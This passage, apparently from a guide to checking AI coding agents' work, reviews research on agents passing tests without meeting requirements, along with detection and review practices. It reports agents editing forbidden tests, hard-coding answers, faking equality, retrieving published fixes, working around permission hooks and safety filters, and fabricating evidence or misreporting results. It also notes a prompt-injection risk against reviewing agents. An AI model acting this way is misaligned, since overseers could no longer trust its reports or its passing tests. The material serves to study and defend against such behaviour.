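Tampering and hard-coding are easier to count in tasks that code cannot pass while following the specification. *ImpossibleBench* creates such tasks by changing the tests of two existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. In the shop, the equivalent would be a test that requires SPRING10 to take 10% off on 1 July. Some tasks contain one wrong expected value, while others contain two assertions that cannot both be true, such as `f(2) == 4` and `f(2) == 5`. An agent that passes must have ignored the specification, changed the test or found a trick.

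The agents had up to ten attempts and received feedback after each. The main instructions told them not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench that contained one wrong value. It passed only 2.9% of the equivalent tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles. The agents used four methods:

- **Editing the test**, which the instructions forbade.
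- **Special cases**, in which the code recognises the test's input and returns the value it expects.
- **A false comparison**, in which the code returns an object that counts as equal to anything.
- **Counting calls**, in which a function gives one answer the first time and another the second time.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheating in the tasks with contradictory assertions. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14% of cases.

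The experiments then varied the conditions. "Puzzles" here means the LiveCodeBench tasks, and both the puzzle and SWE-bench rates come mostly from tasks with contradictory assertions:

| Change | Tasks | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording instead of the loosest | Puzzles | GPT-5 from over 85% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Strict wording instead of a looser one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
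| Hiding the tests | SWE-bench | Fell to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems |
| Making the tests read-only | SWE-bench | Ended successful edits but not the other methods; agents solved ordinary problems about as well as before |
| Letting the agent stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Several attempts instead of one | SWE-bench | Average up from 33% to 38%, while success on ordinary problems rose from 80% to 83% |

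The loosest wording told the agent to pass all the tests. The next one left that out, but GPT-5 and o3 both still cheated in more than 85% of the puzzles, so removing the pressure to pass was evidently not enough. The strictest wording told the agent that if a test was wrong, it should stop, explain the error and leave the code as it should be. The last line of the shop's context file, "stop and ask", gives much the same instruction, so these results support it. They also suggest that the harness should let the agent end the run without passing, because an agent that can only submit another attempt has no good way to follow the instruction.

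Some of this cheating is less serious than the rest. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the original problem, correctly concluded that the test was wrong, reversed the assertion and reported the change in its summary. It broke an explicit rule, but many developers would prefer this to code with a hidden special case. The cheating rates apply only to tasks with a wrong test. Such tests occur in practice, for example when the owner extends a promotion and nobody updates its tests.

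### Held-out tests and model judges as detectors

Cheating was much rarer when the agents could solve the task honestly. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three agents 154 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench, in folders where they could edit everything, including the tests. Nine of the puzzles had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the task. The table shows how often each agent hard-coded answers:

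| Agent | 145 puzzles with sound tests | 9 puzzles with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2 of 9 |

Nine puzzles are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference is large. Teams may therefore prevent more hard-coding by correcting faulty tests than they would catch with any detector.

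Gabor and colleagues compared two ways of detecting the problem. They held out 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, and they had a model judge each solution from the task and the finished code. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Inspection showed that seven of these were reward hacking and three were what the researchers call heuristic solutions, which work only for some inputs. One of the three calculated small cases correctly and printed 0 for large ones. The other four solutions were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

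A failed held-out test proves that the code is wrong but not that the agent cheated. Code can also pass the held-out tests without meeting the requirement. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test, visible and held-out, because the tests covered too few kinds of input.

The model judge did better on these puzzles. On those with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases. On those with faulty tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two known cases. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and people mostly checked solutions that some detector had already flagged, so the judge may have missed others.

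Judges also have more trouble with larger projects. On *ImpossibleBench*, two Claude models detected 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the agent was asked to make Django stop using outdated names for two database settings. It first wrote code that preferred the new names. When the altered test failed, it changed the code to prefer the old names, citing backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

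What a held-out test can detect depends on how it differs from the visible ones. Gabor and colleagues chose theirs at random from the same set, which is enough to expose stored answers. The SpecBench tests combined features and so exposed missing connections as well. The shop could hold out three tests:

- A coupon with a different code and expiry date would reveal hard-coding.
- A saved cart that the customer pays for after the deadline would reveal the faulty checkout.
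- A promotion that ends in January would reveal a repair that subtracts a fixed four hours from UTC.

None of these would find expiry code in the wrong place if they all went through the website.

A held-out test also loses its value once the agent sees its failure report, because the agent can then fit the code to that test as it can to any other. When a held-out test fails, the developer can describe the violated requirement in general terms ("saved carts must also lose expired discounts") and leave out the test's dates and prices. After several rounds of such feedback, the team needs new held-out tests.

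### Looking up the published fix

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use real bugs that developers have since fixed, and the fixes are often public. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain for the coding-agent company Cursor, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. A second model read each run without knowing whether it had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Most of these agents found it on the web, and others found it in the project's stored history, which still contained later changes.

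Jain then removed the history, blocked most internet access and repeated the benchmark in 2026:

| Model | Normal access | History and web blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was less than one point. GPT models generally had smaller differences than the newest Claude models. On a related benchmark with several programming languages, the difference grew from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8, with each model at its highest setting.

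Opus 4.8 depended on published fixes less than the 63% suggests. That figure amounts to about 55% of all tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Blocking the web also doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. The security company Endor Labs confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, nearly always by using fixes it had memorised.

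Retrieved fixes differ from the other failures because the code is usually correct. A developer with a bug in a public library would want the agent to find the official fix. But a benchmark score then measures searching as well as programming, which makes it a poor guide to how an agent will do on a private project like the shop's coupons, where there is no published fix to find.

### Evidence on newer models

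Newer models have since replaced all those tested in the experiments with SpecBench, *ImpossibleBench*, *EvilGenie* and the Angular library. The evidence on these newer models is thinner and comes largely from their developers. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems. It still cheated on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of earlier models.

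Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had completed a task. Through monitoring, Anthropic also caught it working around broken permission hooks and safety filters, though the listed incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

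OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) discusses how a model may reason about how someone will grade it, which complicates all such measurements. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures cheating without a judge by planting a loophole in each of 89 realistic coding tasks and automatically detecting when an agent uses it.

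If newer models obey explicit constraints more often, they should tamper with tests less. Their obedience is weaker evidence that they would avoid failures like the saved cart or the SQL database, where the agents broke no rule. Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, so features probably fit together better in current models' code, but none of the figures above measures this.

### What counts as reward hacking, and why it matters for the remedy

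Researchers disagree about which of these failures count as reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to every positive gap, including the SQL database, which they describe as not deliberate. Ma and colleagues say their unused libraries are not reward hacking because they reserve the term for agents that exploit a flawed measure, and their tests were sound. A correct library passes all 222 tests, the agents couldn't read the test code, and the prompts always asked for a library.

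The paper leaves open whether the agents knew that passing the tests was not the goal, which would be a failure of integrity, or didn't notice the difference, which would be a failure of competence. The agents' notes about matching the tests suggest that they knew. Their final messages, which describe libraries that don't exist, suggest that they may not have noticed.

Other definitions don't depend on the agent's motive. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) bases its definition on the action, so editing a test counts even if the final answer is correct. NIST, the US standards agency, bases its definition on what the evaluation's designer intended. If an agent gets its score in a way the designer didn't intend, the score is misleading, whatever the model understood. By that standard, the retrieved fixes and the unused libraries both count as cheating.

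Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. If Ma and colleagues had added held-out tests that call the library directly, the faulty libraries would have failed them, producing a gap like those on SpecBench.

The cause of a failure matters more to a team than its name because the cause determines the remedy. A rule against cheating would not have helped the agent with the SQL database, which broke no rule. It needed tests that combine features, or a design in which all the parts share one record of the columns. More visible tests would only have given the agent with the lookup table more answers to store, whereas held-out tests would have exposed the table at once. If an agent edits the tests, it helps to make the test files read-only, tell the agent clearly what to do when a test is wrong, and give it a way to stop.

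The unused libraries fall between these cases. A warning may have reduced them with one model, but it didn't with the other, and more tests through the same demo would also have passed. Disabling the library and rerunning the tests exposed them, and this check works whether the agent was cheating or confused. In the shop, it takes one changed line and one test run.

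## Deciding whether a passing change can be merged

Suppose the coupon change passes all its visible tests, first in the harness and then in CI. The team can still run five checks before every customer gets the new code:

| Check | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | Hard-coded answers, features that don't work together | Situations outside the scenarios |
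| A look at changes to the tests | Deleted, skipped or weakened tests | Wrong code that passes sound tests |
| Review by a second model | Bugs visible in the code, edits outside the task | Wishes that nobody wrote down, mistakes that both models make |
| Review by a person | Code that fits the text but not the owner's intention, or that fits the project badly | Subtle bugs in long changes |
| Gradual release with monitoring | Faults that need real customers, data or traffic | Rare faults, and faults that appear months later |

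The first two checks take little effort to run and can reject a change before anyone reads it. Jarmak similarly recommends using the simplest mechanism that can detect each kind of fault.

A held-out scenario tests several steps a customer would take, and the agent cannot access it. In the SpecBench and EvilGenie experiments, such tests exposed code that returned stored answers and features that did not work together.

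The look at the tests starts with one command, which shows every edit to the tests and CI settings on the agent's branch:

```bash
git diff main...HEAD -- tests .github
```

An edit to an old test needs an explanation, but it can be legitimate. For example, an old test that applies SPRING10 and reads the real clock will start to fail in July. The right repair is to give the test a fixed date in June. Changing the expected price to 5000 would also make it pass, but then nothing would check the discount.

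The second model should get the requirements and the change but not the agent's own summary, which may describe work the agent didn't do. Requiring a concrete example with each objection, such as a cart saved on 30 June and paid for on 2 July, helps because the harness can run the example as a test. This separates many real faults from false alarms.

A person can then focus on whether the change does what the owner wants and belongs where the agent put it. The reviewer's decision also has to determine whether the change is merged. Jarmak points out that when a review is only advisory, a rejected change can still be merged.

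In a gradual release, a few customers get the new code first, and the team watches for trouble before extending it to the rest. This works best for common faults. If the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and a fault affects one order in 2,000, a release to 5% of customers has only a 22% chance of producing at least one affected order on the first day. If the shop releases the coupon expiry change in early June, monitoring will also show no expiry faults until 1 July, because no coupon will have expired before then.

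### A checklist for the coupon change

1. **Held-out scenarios.** Enter SPRING10 on 30 June, save the cart and pay on 2 July. The customer pays the full price. Repeat the midnight test with a coupon that ends in January.
2. **Changes to the tests.** The approved tests match the main branch, and someone can explain every edit to an older test.
3. **Second model.** A fresh session, preferably with another company's model, compares the change with the five requirements and gives a failing example for each objection.
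4. **Person.** The owner tries an expired coupon at the checkout. A developer confirms that the expiry rule exists in one place and that the team can undo the database change.
5. **Release.** Staff try a coupon that expires that evening, then 5% of customers get the change, then everyone. The team watches for discounts after expiry and for complaints about valid coupons.

If the code changes after any of these steps, the team should start again.

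### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows the size of the problem most clearly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide what joins a project's code) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches from five models and decided whether they would merge each one. Most of these patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an agent.

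The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. For example, a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Without it, the agents' merge rates were between a third and a half of their benchmark scores.

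Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't solve the reported problem, or the solution has bugs.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch breaks other code.
- **Code quality:** the code is too long, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

The mix of failures changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Many of Claude Opus 4's patches had only quality problems, where earlier models would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

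Maintainers' style preferences don't fully explain the result. METR also counted patches that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being ready, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The agents' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores.

METR also estimated the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

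The comparison with people isn't entirely fair to the agents, because each agent had one attempt, while people normally revise their patches after comments. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers also worked without CI, and their strictness may have varied. On the adjusted scale, the average gap between test results and merge decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer.

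All five models are now old, and METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The share of passing patches that maintainers would reject today is therefore unknown. The study still shows why a team should plan for at least one round of review comments, even when the tests pass.

### Why projects turn down agents' pull requests

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examines real merge decisions, whereas METR's maintainers made hypothetical ones. It covers 33,596 pull requests that five agents submitted to public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Developers merged 71.5% of them. That is a better result than METR's, but the pull requests included easy work such as documentation, and developers could ask for corrections before deciding.

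Projects merged 84% of documentation changes, but 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make software faster. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger. Each additional failed CI check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, which would reduce a 70% chance to about 66%.

To find out why projects rejected the rest, Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests, spread across the five agents. They could still open 562 and assigned one main reason to each:

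| Main reason | Pull requests | Share of the 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 | 41% |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed CI or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Other, such as a missing licence agreement | 35 | 6% |

Two thirds of these pull requests failed for reasons that don't show whether the code was good. Some of the duplicates weren't really failures, because a maintainer had combined several changes into one. Few pull requests failed because of incorrect code, but that doesn't mean the code was usually right, since nobody may have looked at the 228 that got no response.

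Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 8,106 bug-fix pull requests from the same collection. They sorted 326 of the closed, unmerged ones into 12 kinds of failure. The sorting took about 100 hours, or 18 minutes per pull request. Their study isn't independent confirmation because the data overlap.

A team can prevent many of these failures before the agent starts. Someone should check that nobody else is working on coupon expiry, and agree to review the result. Maintainers in the study often wanted small pull requests with a single purpose, so the coupon change shouldn't also tidy up the checkout page.

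### The case for ending human review

If pull requests fail because nobody reads them, one option is to stop requiring human review. Monperrus (2026) makes the strongest form of this argument in *The End of Code Review*. He lists four goals of review: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that agents can serve all four more cheaply. An agent can read the whole file, its history and the tests, whereas a person often sees only the changed lines. It can also write a repair and test it immediately.

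Monperrus thinks that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so the queue of unreviewed changes grows and reviewers start approving code because it looks plausible and passes its tests. He cites research at Microsoft in which human reviews mostly improved maintainability and rarely found deep bugs. He proposes that an independent agent review each routine change and that people step in when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

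He also discusses objections. A model may silently approve a fault it doesn't recognise, so he suggests using several different models and training them to admit uncertainty. A writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment that tells the reviewing agent to approve the change, a problem he says nobody has fully solved. And if an automatic approval causes harm, it may be unclear who is accountable.

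Monperrus's proposal is less radical than the paper's title, since he keeps human oversight for architecture, for security-critical code in regulated systems, and for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception could cover much of a shop's work. For example, no agent could have known whether the checkout was correct before the owner decided what happens to a cart at midnight.

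He also presents no new experiment, and his main measure of agents' ability is that they solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks. But a task counts as solved when the patch passes the tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such patches from older models. Their reviews also suggest that people can find functional faults that tests miss. However, METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. A developer with 20 pull requests waiting may behave more like the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment, most of whom let a clearly dangerous command through.

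### Faults, false alarms and favouritism

A model reviewer can replace a person only if it catches enough faults without raising too many false alarms. Monperrus cites studies in which models find the same categories of defect as people, or write comments of similar quality. Neither result shows what share of faults the models catch, and reliable figures for current models in ordinary code review are hard to find.

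The closest evidence comes from narrower tasks. On *ImpossibleBench*, model judges missed much of the cheating on tasks from real projects, and Anthropic's auto mode missed about one in six cases in which an agent had done more than it was allowed to. Both results suggest that a model reviewer is useful but misses too much to be the only check. Neither measures how often a model reviewer would notice that a saved cart keeps an expired discount.

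A team can measure its own reviewer, but simple agreement with a person is misleading. Jarmak gives an example that works out as follows for 100 changes:

| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves | 85 | 5 |
| Person rejects | 5 | 5 |

The person and the model agree on 90 of the 100 changes. But each approves 90% of the changes, so two reviewers who approved at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If the person was right every time, the model approved half of the faulty changes, and half of the changes it rejected were sound.

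Faulty changes may also be too rare for an ordinary sample to give a reliable catch rate. In another of Jarmak's examples, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a typical sample of 100 contains two, and missing one lowers the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. The shop could add changes with planted faults, but it shouldn't then use that sample to estimate how common faulty changes normally are.

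Models also seem to favour their own work. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), more capable models showed no less of this bias and sometimes showed more. An agent that reviews its own coupon code may therefore judge it too leniently, and a newer model won't necessarily be stricter.

Even leading models need someone to check their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A reviewer who accepts a model's explanation of its results can also miss an error, because the model may misread its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it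 was testing. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra reported this as a key finding about the models.

The evidence therefore supports part of Monperrus's proposal. A second model is worth having, particularly one from another company, but there is too little evidence that it can replace a person when money or customer data is at stake. For routine work, a team can hand over one type of change at a time. Epoch did something similar with basic charts, which it now partly automates because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.

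### Simulated users in AppLooper

Model reviewers usually read code. In AppLooper, the system by He and colleagues that also has a separate testing agent, models use the finished application instead. The owner first confirms the requirements, which the system then freezes. The release check has four main parts:

1. **Simulated users.** The system invents several users, each with a role, a device, habits and a list of steps to carry out. They have to complete their tasks in a real browser and may not read the source code. They report only problems they encounter.
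2. **Simulated owner.** Another agent retests points that the real owner has raised. It may not guess the owner's other wishes, and it has to abstain if the evidence is insufficient.
3. **Independent evaluation.** An evaluating agent compares the application with the frozen requirements, the test results and the list of known defects. If the version is good enough, the system freezes it too.
4. **The owner's decision.** The owner carries out the main tasks in an isolated copy and then approves, returns or postpones the release. Approval covers only that version.

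For the shop, one simulated user could be a parent who fills a basket on a phone in the evening and pays the next morning. That user would run into the expired cart even if nobody had written a test for it, as long as paying late was among the habits invented for the user.

He and colleagues describe a simpler loop for comparison, in which Claude Code gets feedback from an evaluator for up to 50 steps. But they report no results for either that loop or AppLooper, so it's unknown whether the simulated users find faults that ordinary acceptance tests miss. They cite Seshadri and colleagues, who found that how well an agent appeared to perform depended on which model simulated the user. AppLooper labels findings from simulated users as simulated and stores them separately from real people's reactions.

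Some evidence supports keeping the owner in the process. Tang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, studied real sessions in which an agent misunderstood or overstepped what the developer wanted. Of the visible cases that were eventually resolved, 91.49% needed an explicit correction from the user. Tang and colleagues found their cases through developers' complaints, so they would have missed problems that agents noticed and fixed themselves.

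### Hidden scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM, which sells access-management software, has removed human code review. McCarthy (2026), the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, describes the method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. His team started in July 2025 with a "hands off" charter and an experiment to see how far it could get without writing code by hand. By February 2026, its rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. People still define what the software should do, the scenarios it has to handle and the constraints that matter.

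Ordinary tests soon proved insufficient. The agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. The team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code so that agents couldn't rewrite them. A language model judges the results. The team calls its measure satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

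StrongDM's software depends on services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so the team also built imitations of six of them. The imitations let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

The fraction of runs that succeed is a suitable measure for software that contains a language model and behaves differently from run to run, but it can hide a scenario that fails every time. Suppose the shop runs 20 scenarios 50 times each. If the saved cart keeps its expired discount in all 50 runs and every other scenario passes, satisfaction is still 95%. The shop would need a pass mark for each scenario as well as for the total.

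McCarthy's account shows that a company is willing to work this way, but not that the results are as good as they would be with human review. He gives no figures for defects, security incidents or failed releases, and no comparison with reviewed code. He also doesn't report how often the judging model is right, what score is high enough for release, or how closely the imitations match the real services.

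It's also unclear how well the scenarios stay hidden from the agents. McCarthy writes that they are "often" outside the codebase, and that scenarios and specs drive the agents until the software converges. If the agents received detailed reports of failed scenarios, those scenarios would in effect become visible tests.

Willison (2026) had seen a demo of the method when he wrote *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, but a demo can't show how often the software fails later. The missing figures matter more because the company sells security software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that a team building such software treats human review as an obstacle. A mistake in access management could let a stranger into a customer's systems, whereas one in the coupon code costs the shop a few discounts.

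## What teams gain, and when the workflow is worth its cost

Writing specs, approving tests and reviewing changes take people's time. The workflow is worthwhile if agents save more time than that, or if it prevents faults that would have been worse than the lost time. Most published evidence is about the time agents save, and much of it comes from companies that sell agents.

### Randomised trials

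METR, which doesn't sell coding tools, ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Robbes and colleagues point out that the developers accepted only 44% of the generated code and spent 9% of their time waiting for the AI. The agent was also less capable than later ones, and the developers used it interactively instead of handing over whole tasks.

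In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the true saving was larger.

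In an older trial by Peng and colleagues, 95 programmers each had to write a small web server, and those with GitHub's Copilot finished 55% faster. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, but the task probably explains more of the difference from METR's result. A small new program needs little knowledge of existing code, whereas METR's developers already knew their projects better than the AI did.

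None of these trials tested requirement-driven development, though a study by Kumar and colleagues comes a little closer. They observed 19 developers using the editor Cursor, and those who handed over a whole task at once succeeded less often than those who split it up. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked knowledge specific to the project, and supplying it helped. But the developers chose how to work, so the more skilled ones may have been more likely to split tasks.

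### What a spec adds to a review

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a small controlled experiment on the method, by an author who openly supports it. Models generated two versions of a banking service, which departed from the agreed design in 11 and 10 places. Five reviewers each examined both versions but couldn't run the code. They had the spec and design documents for one version and only a list of the service's functions for the other.

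| Average per review | With the spec | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a specific requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Time | 48.4 minutes | 26.7 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The spec made reviews 81% longer without helping people find more faults. The 0% in the second row was inevitable, because nobody can cite a requirement they haven't seen. Still, reviewers without the spec often couldn't tell whether odd behaviour was intended. With the spec, a developer can show that the code is wrong without having to argue about it.

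The experiment had only five people. The article gives p = 0.043 for the difference in time, but an exact version of the same test cannot produce a p-value below 0.06 with so few people, even if all five are slower. Banking also has rules that most developers know, such as that a transfer must not create money. A spec might well help reviewers find more faults when nobody could guess the rules, such as that the shop's coupons expire at midnight in New York. When three models did 90 reviews instead, they found about 38% of the faults with or without the spec.

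The article also reports that a weak model had a pass rate of 23.8% on the banking service, whether it wrote code directly or wrote a spec and the code in one reply. When it wrote the spec and then implemented it in a fresh step, the rate rose to 45%. With a sample of four, this increase could be chance (p ≈ 0.18), and it could also come from the extra pass the model got by working in two steps.

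On single functions, two strong models reached 59% when they wrote code immediately, 92% when they wrote a spec first, and 95% when they thought about edge cases first without writing a spec. For small tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from thinking before coding, which many current models do anyway. On the banking service, using a spec raised the weaker model's result by about 21 points and a strong model's by about 2, because the strong model had little room to improve.

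### Figures from companies and laboratories

Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI was generating 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, though engineers still had to approve it. The article also cites a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they committed in 2025. Neither figure measures time saved, which METR's developers badly misjudged.

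OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to what a team wants to know. It estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. OpenAI sells these agents, but it published the weak results too. The figures, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them, are:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
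|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may partly reflect a change in the tasks researchers assigned, not just greater ability. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days, which few teams could justify for an online shop.

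Google DeepMind, another laboratory that sells its models, reported in October 2026 that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. According to Decrypt, it also saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements are compatible, because agents may contribute a great deal under supervision. The 88% figure is more useful for a team planning people's time.

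Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures the quality of finished code by scoring solutions on criteria for whether a project could merge them. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest listed score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On the previous version of the benchmark, where the reference solutions changed far fewer files and lines, the two models scored 54.6% and 53.3%. The scores combine many criteria, so they aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. Still, they suggest that newer models also produce changes that pass the tests but don't deserve merging, as METR found with earlier models. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin.

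### How quick the checking has to be

A success rate of 46% can save a lot of time or none, depending on how long it takes to find out whether the agent succeeded. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes *c* minutes. If the person redoes every failed task from the start, the average time with the agent is

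c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than *T* only if *c* is smaller than *p* × *T*. For a task of three hours, the limits are:

| Agent's success rate | Most time a person can spend on instructions and checks |
|---|---|
| 25% | 45 minutes |
| 46% | 83 minutes |
| 79% | 142 minutes |

The calculation overstates the agent's benefit by assuming that the check catches every failure, and understates it by assuming that a failed attempt is worthless. In the InfoQ experiment, a review with the spec took 48 minutes and missed about half of the faults. At a success rate of 25%, that review alone would use up the whole saving.

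The best economic argument for automated tests is that a person approves the midnight test once, and the harness can then check the same condition after every edit at almost no cost. Without a spec or tests, someone has to judge each result by hand. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* suggests that, for most work with agents, total cost is probably lowest somewhere between no spec and a full formal one.

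Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case where checking an agent's answers was worth the trouble. In 2025, Luu had Codex search a project's history for the commit that introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible commit and produced a convincing video of the bug. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had staged the video in an artificial browser environment. The next commit it named was the right one, and the agent still saved him a lot of time. Testing one commit is much quicker than searching them all, so even an agent that fabricates evidence can be useful for this kind of task.

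### A C compiler built against a test suite

Reports on single projects describe larger gains, but they rarely include a comparison. Claude's C Compiler is the exception, because other researchers later tested it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which sells Claude, described the project in February 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for about two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, and produced a compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

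The conditions were unusually good. A public standard defines C, so nobody had to write the requirement. Tests also existed, including the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to find bugs. Carlini put most of his own work into the tests and the feedback the agents received.

Compiling the Linux kernel is one enormous task, so all the agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile a random selection of the kernel's files while Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files from Claude's compiler. This let different agents look for different bugs at the same time.

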